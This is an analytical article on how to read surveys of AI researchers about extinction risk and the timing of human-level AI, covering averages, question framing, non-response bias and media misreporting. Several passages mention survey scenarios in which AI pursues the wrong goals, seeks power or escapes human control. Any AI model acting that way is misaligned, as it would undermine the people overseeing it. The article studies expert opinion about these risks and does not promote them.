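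The same jump affects the best-known result of the 2024 round. The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, or by about an eighth. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered in 2024 gave at least 10%, compared with between 46% and 47% in 2023 when the shares in the table are combined. That rise of four or five points is too large to put down to chance in who answered which question, but it is much smaller than a doubling.

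A less obvious inconsistency is between the direct questions and the five-part one. In 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% on the five-part question, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% on a direct question. The survey gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. Respondents to the five-part question also had to assume that HLMI arrives, which should raise the first figure if anything. The most likely cause is the format. People who divide 100% among five outcomes have to take each point they add to catastrophe from another outcome, while people who give a single number don't have to consider the alternatives.

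AI Impacts emphasises that the median was 5% or 10% whichever way it asked the question. That supports the claim that at least half of respondents put the risk at 5% or more, but not that 16.2%, or any other single mean, represents researchers' views however they are asked.

### What a typed "5%" might mean

Grace says she included disempowerment in the direct questions to cover everything that would effectively end the human story. She concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction, and she suspects the fraction is low. Some people who wrote comments mentioned other catastrophes, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. We therefore can't tell from the survey what respondents think of Evan Hubinger's claim, which was about AI killing all humans.

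The answers may also be too high because people are bad at expressing very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage.

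Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this affects her results much. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to type a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant a tiny fraction. If the problem were serious, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines should have given lower figures than the rest, because they had more practice with rare events. Their figures were similar or somewhat higher.

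These are good reasons to think that most people who typed 5% meant something near 5%, but they don't show how the same researchers would have answered after reading about lightning. Grace knew of no other study that had found such an effect, and she points out that even if it is real, the lower answers wouldn't necessarily be better.

### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. These invented answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.4%, almost the same as the real answers to the general question in 2023.

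The two most worried researchers account for 120 of those 164 points, so the mean isn't a typical answer. Seven of the ten gave a figure below the mean, and nobody gave one close to it.

The median better describes an ordinary respondent. The mean, 16.4%, is the probability you would arrive at if you had no idea which of the ten to believe and gave each of them equal weight. Using it may be reasonable for someone deciding how much to spend on precautions, because the possibility that the most worried researcher is right should affect that decision. But equal weighting treats the person who said 80% as being as good a judge as the person who said 1%, and the survey provides no evidence about who is the better judge.

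Neither average shows how much people disagree, so it helps to also report what share of respondents gave high or low answers. In this example, four in ten researchers say at least 10%, and four in ten say 2% or less. In the real 2024 answers to the three direct questions, 51% said at least 10%, and 26% said at least 25%.

Surveys can use different kinds of average for different results. The 5% for extinction is the median answer, but Grace and colleagues obtained the 2047 date for HLMI by averaging all the respondents' forecasts. They sometimes call 2047 the "median year", meaning the year when the averaged forecast reaches a 50% probability, not the year that the middle respondent gave.

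### The same machines, 56 years apart

The survey has two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. Some respondents get the HLMI question, which is about every *task*, and others get the FAOL question, which is about every *occupation*. Both include instructions to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents are therefore forecasting when machines could do the work, not when employers will use them.

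A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but they were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or bans, though it is hard to see how that alone could add half a century. The FAOL question also comes after respondents have forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and have thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that occupation may well lead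 them to give a later date for all jobs. Respondents may also see a bigger difference between tasks and occupations than the survey's designers do.

Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they started working in it, which gives a third way to calculate a date. If someone has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance in that time, it will need another twenty years at the same speed. In 2023 the median result of this calculation was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Two of the three methods therefore gave roughly two decades, but this one covers only the respondent's own area and ignores any acceleration, so it isn't a true check on the other two.

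News stories usually report only the HLMI date, and leaving out the other greatly changes how urgent planning seems. A government that expected such machines in 2042 would already be late in planning for them. If it expected them in 2098, it would be planning for something most of today's officials won't live to see. Anyone who quotes one date should quote the other, because the survey doesn't show which is closer to what researchers believe.

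These two dates are separate from respondents' forecasts of explosive progress. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

### Asking for a year or asking for a percentage

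The earlier comparison of fixed probabilities with fixed years showed that the form of the answer matters too. The *fixed-probabilities* version uses chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the *fixed-years* version uses periods of 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last period is 40 years because of a mistake in an early round, which the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

The fixed-years version produced later dates than the other version in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, answers to the fixed-years version put HLMI 34 years away, in roughly 2057, and answers to the other version put it 17 years away, in roughly 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two. A different mix of the two versions would have produced a different published date, even if respondents' views were the same.

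The surveys can still track change, just as a bathroom scale that reads several kilos too high can still show whether you have gained weight. The slower version produced 34 years in 2023, which was less than the 37 years from both versions together in 2022. Respondents did expect HLMI sooner than before, even though the survey can't establish exactly how soon.

### What the analysts add

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the date 2047 comes from combining thousands of these pairs into one forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, divides this work into two steps and shows that both require judgement calls.

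The analyst first fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers to estimate the probability for the years between and after them. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 30% within 40. She never said when the chance would reach 50%, so that date depends partly on the analyst's choice of curve, which determines how steeply the probability rises after her last answer. Grace and colleagues use gamma distributions, but other curves could fit her three answers just as closely and reach 50% in a different year.

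In the second step, Grace and colleagues combine everyone's curves by taking the mean probability for each year. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI within twenty years at 60%, 55% and 5%. The mean is 40%, so the combined forecast gives HLMI less than an even chance by then. An analyst who took the median of the same answers would get 55%, which is more than an even chance.

In 2022 the team replaced answers of "never" with the latest year that any other respondent gave. In 2023 it recorded them as 100 million years instead. One such answer among a thousand ordinary ones would push a simple average of years to about 100,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because a person who says "never" adds a zero for each year. The team also threw out answers that made no sense, including those from 206 people in 2023 who gave lower probabilities for later years.

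Adamczewski's work is a reason to rely less on any exact date. A shift from 2060 to 2047 under the same method is evidence that opinions moved, but the 2047 date itself depends on choices that another careful analyst might have made differently. AI Impacts published new charts and made its code public in December 2024, so readers who disagree with one of these choices can change it and see how the result differs.

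The graph of the forecasts can also mislead. The band around the average is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, which makes the average more precise, not because researchers had come closer to agreeing. Individual forecasts still differed widely, and even the averaged forecast reached 10% in 2027 but 50% only in 2047.

### Most researchers worry about false information first

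The extinction questions get most of the attention, but respondents also rated how much concern eleven other scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The table shows the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the five that worried the most people in 2023. For the last three, Portfolio gives only a range for 2024.

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
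| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |

Scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals ranked much lower. In 2024, 46% of respondents thought one such scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% thought so of another. A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the question doesn't separate the two. Deepfakes already exist, so a respondent could rate them a greater concern while believing that a rogue AI, though improbable, would be far worse.

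Four of the top five scenarios involve, or could easily involve, people using AI against others or for their own gain, and none requires an AI that resists its makers. In 2023, respondents also estimated how likely some advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. That trait is central to a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction. Respondents were more pessimistic about understanding AI systems, with about 61% thinking it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices.

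Many researchers who see serious risks also think the public's fears are mistaken. In 2023, 55% of respondents said people's concerns about future AI were "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" due to misunderstanding AI research. A journalist could quote that figure accurately to reassure readers or to argue that experts have contempt for the public. But the figure doesn't show which concerns respondents had in mind. Someone could think the public is wrong about robots with guns but right about the scale of the danger.

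### Support for safety research, but no agreement about speed

The survey defines AI safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. In 2016, 49% of respondents thought society should prioritize it more than it did at the time. The share rose to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. This is one of the clearest majorities in the series, but respondents in each round were judging the priority society gave it that year. If safety research grew between 2016 and 2024, later respondents were asking for more than earlier ones were.

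Another group of questions concerns Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. A researcher can believe a danger is real and still think this is the wrong time to work on it, perhaps because the systems that would pose it don't exist yet.

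In the question about speed, respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 39% chose faster progress, 27% the current speed and 35% slower progress. In 2024, 34% chose faster, 29% current and 34% slower. The total share choosing slower progress barely changed, but the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

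An opponent of a slowdown could use the 2024 answers to report that 63% of researchers preferred the current speed or faster, and a supporter could report that 63% preferred the current speed or slower. Both would be right, because both figures include the 29% who preferred the current speed. The question also isn't about policy. Someone might feel most hopeful about slower progress but oppose any law that would bring it about, because they expect the law to fail or to help a rival country.

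### How the figures change when others report them

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that followed the 2023 results in early January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. For example, the opening sentence of Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* attributes to leading AI scientists the view that there is "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity".

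That sentence presents the median of a very wide range of answers as a shared opinion. It leaves out disempowerment, so it reports a probability of extinction that the survey never measured. It also pairs the number from one question with the event from another, since the question about losing control of AI had a median of 10%. Readers who noticed only the headline might think respondents nearly agreed on a precise risk, though the survey found little agreement.

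The median (5%) and the mean (16.2%) are also easy to confuse. Calling 5% the mean would understate it by more than two-thirds. A writer who wanted to alarm people could call 16.2% the typical researcher's estimate, although most respondents gave a much lower one.

Specialists also misdescribe the survey questions. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL as an example of a framing effect, but they describe HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The RAND version is much easier to achieve, so a reader would expect machines to reach it decades before full automation. The gap would then seem a sensible result of asking two different questions, not a framing effect.

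Even the original paper, by Grace and colleagues, says in one place that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10% chance" of extinction or disempowerment, and in another that they gave "at least 10%". The second wording must be right. If 51% of respondents to the question about losing control had given more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%, but it was exactly 10%.

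TIME reported the result accurately in a sentence no longer than Gizmodo's. It said that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe outcomes. This wording attributes the estimate to the respondents, doesn't imply that they agreed on a number, and includes the outcomes short of extinction.

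## Check who answered and who did not

In December 2024, 51% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. About nine in ten of the researchers invited did not respond, so non-response bias could make the 51% wrong for the field as a whole.

### From 19,874 invitations to 1,489 answers

The table uses the numbers in Portfolio to track the 2024 sample from the invitation to the extinction question. The last row combines all three versions of the question.

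| Stage | People left | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Invited by email | 19,874 | Anyone who didn't publish at the six venues in 2023, or whose address AI Impacts couldn't find |
| Responded | 2,052 | 17,822 people who didn't respond |
| Analysed | 1,580 | 472 people whom AI Impacts had invited by mistake |
| Counted on the extinction question | 1,489 | 91 people without a usable answer |

People invited by mistake sent 472 of the responses, or 23% of the total. Removing these responses shouldn't bias the result, as long as AI Impacts identified the people by their publications and not by their opinions. The response rate is harder to calculate, because some of the people who never replied were presumably invited by mistake too. If mistaken invitations were also 23% of the full list, about 15,300 invitations went to the right people, and the 1,580 remaining responses still give a response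 rate of about 10%.

The 91 missing answers matter very little. If all 91 people had answered below 10%, the share answering at least 10% would drop from 51% to 48%. If they had all answered 10% or more, it would rise to 54%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 17,822 people who didn't respond to the survey.

Grace and colleagues give more detail about where people dropped out of the 2023 round. Of the 3,270 people who opened that survey, 492 left without answering anything. Even if all 492 thought the risk was negligible, including them would have lowered the share who put it at 10% or more from 46–47% to about 40%. More than 15,000 others had working addresses but never opened the survey.

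### What the missing nine tenths could change

Suppose exactly a tenth of researchers answered, and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance. Call these the worried researchers. If *q* is the share of worried people among those who didn't answer, the share in the whole population is

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × *q*

If none of the people who didn't answer are worried, *q* is zero and the share of the whole population that is worried is about 5%. If all of them are, the share is about 95%. The survey can't narrow this range without an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

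Neither extreme is believable. The share would be 5% only if every worried researcher on the list answered, along with only about one in twenty of the rest. Under the milder assumption that people who didn't answer are half as likely to be worried as people who did, *q* is 25.5% and the population share is about 28%.

For the true share to be 28%, about 18% of worried researchers would have to have answered, compared with 7% of the others, making worried researchers about 2.7 times as likely to answer. The next table shows the true share implied by other ratios.

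| How likely worried researchers were to answer, compared with others | Share of all researchers who are worried |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| 2.7 times as likely | 28% |
| 5 times as likely | 17% |

These shares depend on the ratio, not the response rate itself, so even a survey with a 60% response rate can be badly wrong. A low response rate matters because it allows a large ratio.

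The same arithmetic applies to changes between rounds. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the share of worried respondents rose from 46–47% to 51%. If worried researchers were as likely as others to answer in 2023 but 1.2 times as likely in 2024, the share would have risen this much even if nobody had changed their mind.

A larger sample wouldn't solve this. With 1,489 answers, the 51% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points from chance alone. Ten times as many invitations and answers would cut that to under one point, but if worried people were still 2.7 times as likely to answer, the result would still be 51% when the true figure was 28%. You would learn more from a hundred researchers picked at random if all of them answered, because the margin of error would be about ten points, which is much narrower than a range from 5% to 95%.

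### A Harvard audience that knew the subject

Self-selection is strongest when people know what a survey or event is about before they decide to take part. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and the moderator, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the event. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reports that the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or disempowerment before the talk. The AI researchers who answered the original version of the question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%.

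About 180 people attended, and 129 of them (roughly 72%) completed the first survey. That response rate is several times higher than AI Impacts has achieved, but everyone surveyed had already chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

Self-selection explains only part of the gap between 50.5% and 16.2%. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out some of the ways a catastrophe might be prevented. They also offered seven ranges instead of a blank box, and calculated the mean from each range's midpoint. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million would have picked "under 5%" and counted as 2.5%. The audience weren't AI researchers. About half worked outside academia, 15% were retired, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. AI had also advanced in the more than two years since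 the 2023 survey.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the same words other pollsters had used, so differences in wording can't explain differences in the answers. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The dates and populations still differ, but a gap of more than fifty points on one campus is hard to explain unless people who already held this view were more likely to attend.

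### How AI Impacts tried to prevent the bias

AI Impacts tries to prevent this self-selection by not telling invitees that the survey covers extinction. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". The opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) was just as neutral, describing a study of progress in AI that would take about 15 minutes and asking for people's best guesses.

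The disguise isn't perfect, because the invitations named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, which had been in the news. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of affiliations and logos, including Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares now leads. The combinations made no systematic difference to the response rate, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. The response rate also wouldn't have changed if a logo had attracted worried people and put off the same number of others.

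The team also tried to get more people of every opinion to answer. In 2023 it offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, each 5% of the list. The paid group was much more likely to respond, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Money and reminders should help reduce bias because they give people with no interest in AI's future a reason to take part.

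The team looked up public information about 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

These gaps matter only if the groups hold different opinions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers. Even if half of the men and none of the women were worried, correcting the share of women would change the overall share who were worried by less than two points. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and gave higher median risks, so the shortage of people from Asia probably made the results slightly less alarming.

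### Two people can match on every known trait and still disagree

All these comparisons use traits that the team could look up, which excludes opinions that people have never stated. Suppose two men work at the same university and have the same number of citations. One is worried about AI and answers the survey, while the other finds the subject silly and deletes the email. If this happened across the whole list, respondents and non-respondents would look identical in the comparisons, but the results would still be badly biased.

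Comparing late answers with early ones would give better evidence about the people who never answered. In 2022 the response rate was about 8–9% before the repeated reminders and about 17% after them, so roughly half of the respondents needed prompting. People who answer only after the fourth email are probably more like those who never answer than people who reply on the first day are. If late respondents were less worried than early ones, that would suggest the non-respondents were less worried still. The appendix on participation bias by Grace and colleagues doesn't report this comparison, and it doesn't compare the opinions of the paid and unpaid pilot groups either.

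Partial answers have received more attention. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. In 2022, only 73% finished, which makes such protest much harder to rule out for that round.

In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, Grace relies most on a check that uses respondents' opinions. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Grace argues that someone who has barely thought about a subject is unlikely to have taken the survey because of it.

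This is good evidence, but the Harvard survey shows its limits. Before the talk, people there who had heard little about the subject also gave about the same estimates as those who knew it well. The same check would therefore have found no problem with that audience, even though it had obviously selected itself. AI Impacts is in a better position mainly because it hid the topic, whereas the Harvard audience could tell the topic from the book's title.

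Grace acknowledges that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the results change. If a large payment persuaded most of a small random group to answer, researchers could compare their answers with those from the ordinary survey to estimate what it had missed.

### What the critics said, and whether the replies work

Scientific American ran its January 2024 criticism under the headline "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", with a subheading that said only that the survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". Only the subheading is fair, because nobody can show that the survey exaggerates researchers' concern without knowing what the non-respondents think.

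In her FAQ, Grace addresses the same suspicion, that worried people were more eager to take part. She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably over-represented, and that a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of such machines, which she treats as a rough upper limit on the safety community's share. Even if all of them were worried, about 40% of the other respondents would be too, so a campaign by safety researchers can't explain the result.

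Grace's reply doesn't rule out a milder bias among everyone else. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If people with that opinion were 1.4 times as likely to answer as the others, they would make up only half of all researchers, and with any larger ratio the true median would drop below 5%. A ratio of 1.4 wouldn't be unusual, since AI Impacts found larger differences in response rates between men and women and between academia and industry. The exact median is therefore less certain than she suggests, but the broader finding that a large minority of researchers take the risk seriously would hold even if the bias were much stronger.

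Some people might also avoid the survey because they object to it. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 people did, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to draw attention away from "systemic problems". Grace thinks such objectors could be something like 10% of non-respondents at most. If so, and if none of them were worried, the 2024 figure would fall from 51% to about 46%. But 12 answers are far too few to establish the 10%, and the people who gave them were also self-selected.

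Grace responds to the complaint that the response rate is low by saying that it is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a similar recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. This shows that AI Impacts ran the survey competently, but not that the respondents are typical, because a survey with a normal response rate can still be very biased. Grace also replies that the survey is large, but a large sample can be biased too.

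In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results, one reader doubted that such a broad group could all be experts. Another replied that the survey was aimed at people who publish on machine learning, not specialists in risk. That is correct, but the objection still applies to headlines that call the respondents experts without saying what they are experts in.

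Critics have also pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund AI safety work. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. Although readers can't check her motives, they can check that the team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data. These steps make it hard to adjust the analysis to get a preferred result, but they don't affect who answers.

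The critics disagree about the direction of the bias. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. They and Scientific American could both be right. An invitation about "the future of AI progress" may appeal most to people who expect AI to change the world, and such people could give higher chances to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, as well as earlier dates for HLMI.

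### Researchers who never got an invitation

AI Impacts acknowledges, according to Portfolio, that staff at the leading AI companies are less likely to be invited to its survey because they now publish less. Judging by 2023, people in industry who are invited are also less likely to respond.

The absence of company researchers probably makes the forecast dates later, since those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* were less sceptical of explosive growth than the academics. The effect on the risk estimates is harder to predict. People who expect faster progress may also expect less time to make AI safe, but people who think AI is dangerous may be less willing to work on it. In the 2023 survey, the median risk estimate was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents.

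Adding company staff would hardly change a simple count, because there are too few of them. If they made up 5% of the combined group and 80% of them were worried, the worried share would rise from 51% to about 52%. They may still deserve separate attention for what they know. Participants in the same interviews often raised the concern that AI progress could accelerate in secret, in which case people who publish at conferences would be among the last to find out.

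AI Impacts set out to survey AI researchers, so the absence of people outside machine learning isn't non-response bias. It becomes a problem only when someone presents the results as the opinion of experts in general. Including outsiders would probably lower the risk estimates, though that depends on which outsiders are added. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, 0.38% among superforecasters, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk in general.

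## Compare surveys that seem to disagree

Computer scientists disagreed about the danger of AI long before AI Impacts began surveying them. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American researchers, asking them about, among other things, the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

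Michie's respondents gave different answers to the same question. When two modern surveys seem to contradict each other, it is usually because their organisers asked different questions or chose different kinds of people. In one recent survey, 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry, while in another the median researcher gave extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance, and both results can be right.

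### "One in three" depends on who replied

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom emailed a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. They defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". The RAND review mistakenly attributed this easier definition to AI Impacts. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

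The mean answers were 13% for "on balance bad" and 18% for "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom added these and reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad outcome from the development of superintelligence, although the question was only about HLMI. The four groups gave very different answers.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Bad or extremely bad (mean) | Extremely bad alone (mean) |
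|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 35% | 18% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 36% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 21% | 8% |
| Everyone | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and people who attended were far more likely to reply. Attendees of the conferences on general intelligence made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, and they were the most worried. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the 31% to about 25% and the 18% to about 12%. This assumes that the people who didn't reply agreed with those in their group who did.

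That assumption may be wrong. The invitation said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which probably put off people who thought the subject was silly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the first conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied, and three of them answered. They used these answers to check the forecast dates for HLMI, but three answers are too few to show what the rest thought about dates, let alone harm.

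### A gap that comes from the choice of average

In 2019 another team asked machine-learning researchers almost the same five-part question. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, the team invited all 2,652 authors from two leading 2018 conferences and the people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The question about long-run effects was answered by 373 people, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

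This is one-ninth of Müller and Bostrom's 18%, but the 18% is a mean, and the mean in 2019 was 7%. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a mean of 8%, so the two surveys hardly disagree when you compare means with means and technical researchers with technical researchers.

The 2019 team concluded that researchers were optimistic, partly because of an average score. The team chose a score for each of five outcomes, including 1 for "on balance good" and 0 for neutral, and weighted the scores by the probabilities respondents gave. The average was 0.59. The scale presumably runs from 2 for the best outcome to −2 for the worst, which would make human extinction only twice as bad as an "on balance bad" outcome. Respondents gave the worst outcome a mean chance of 7%, so the average would have been negative if the team had scored that outcome below about −10.

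### Etzioni asked for a date and reported a verdict on danger

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to find out what eminent researchers thought of Bostrom's book. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his one-question poll to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for their contributions to the field, and 80 replied. The poll gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it.

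| Answer | Share of the 80 fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added together the last two rows and reported that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He also criticised Müller and Bostrom for relying on conference attendees and members of a Greek association. MIT Technology Review published his article that September as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

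Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni's poll, unlike Müller and Bostrom's, had not asked about any threat to humanity. Bostrom's argument also didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Someone can expect a dangerous technology in fifty years and think it sensible to start preparing now, so the date they predict doesn't show how much risk they see.

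Müller and Bostrom's figures support the reply. Among the most cited authors they surveyed, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050, and the group thought machines might take decades more to greatly surpass people. At least half of these authors would therefore have had to choose "more than 25 years" or "never" on Etzioni's form. Yet the group's mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 21%. Etzioni's "more than 25 years" option also covers both 2042 and the year 3000, which have very different implications for anyone deciding whether to prepare.

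Etzioni could fairly have claimed that a quarter of the fellows who replied saw no threat from superintelligence, because they thought it was impossible. But that share depends on the question and on who is asked. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those who voted thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4% answered "never" when asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing.

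### Why 3% and 10% can both be right

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran the largest of these surveys, published in 2025. According to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers in universities, companies and governments in over 90 countries. Karanam gives the wording of one open-ended question as "What worries you most about AI?"

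Only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest concern. The title of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) misstates this result, because respondents who named another concern may also worry about existential risk.

Suppose the same hundred researchers answered both the UCL question and AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. Three of them name existential risk as their main worry, and 51 give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, as respondents did in December 2024. At least 48 must then see a risk of 10% or more while naming something else as their main worry. One of them might be certain that AI is already spreading false information and put the chance of eventual catastrophe at 10%.

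People also mention a subject less often when nobody has suggested it to them. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their choice. When the interviewer read out a list that included the economy, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they had to think of an issue themselves. The UCL researchers didn't offer a list, so respondents could have named any other worry instead. The researchers also had to sort thousands of written answers into categories, and an answer that said only "losing control" might or might not have counted towards the 3%.

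People who see a 10% chance of extinction may still not name it first, because a risk with no deadline may feel less pressing than a fraud happening this week. AI Impacts' question also covers disempowerment, which some people may picture as much milder than death. Still, Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of death from a plane or a drug. This objection has some force, and the 3% is a reason to doubt that everyone who types "10%" lives in fear of extinction.

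The best way to settle this would be to put both questions to the same people. The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* came fairly close by measuring both concern and expected severity. Its experts ranked "overreliance and unsafe use" eighth of 24 risks when they chose their three main concerns, but 20th by severity. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts could choose any risk as a concern but rated severity only in their own areas of expertise. Still, it shows that the risks a panel worries about most can differ from those it expects to do the most damage.

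The UCL result is therefore fair evidence against the claim that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it isn't evidence that they think extinction is very unlikely, because respondents weren't asked for a probability.

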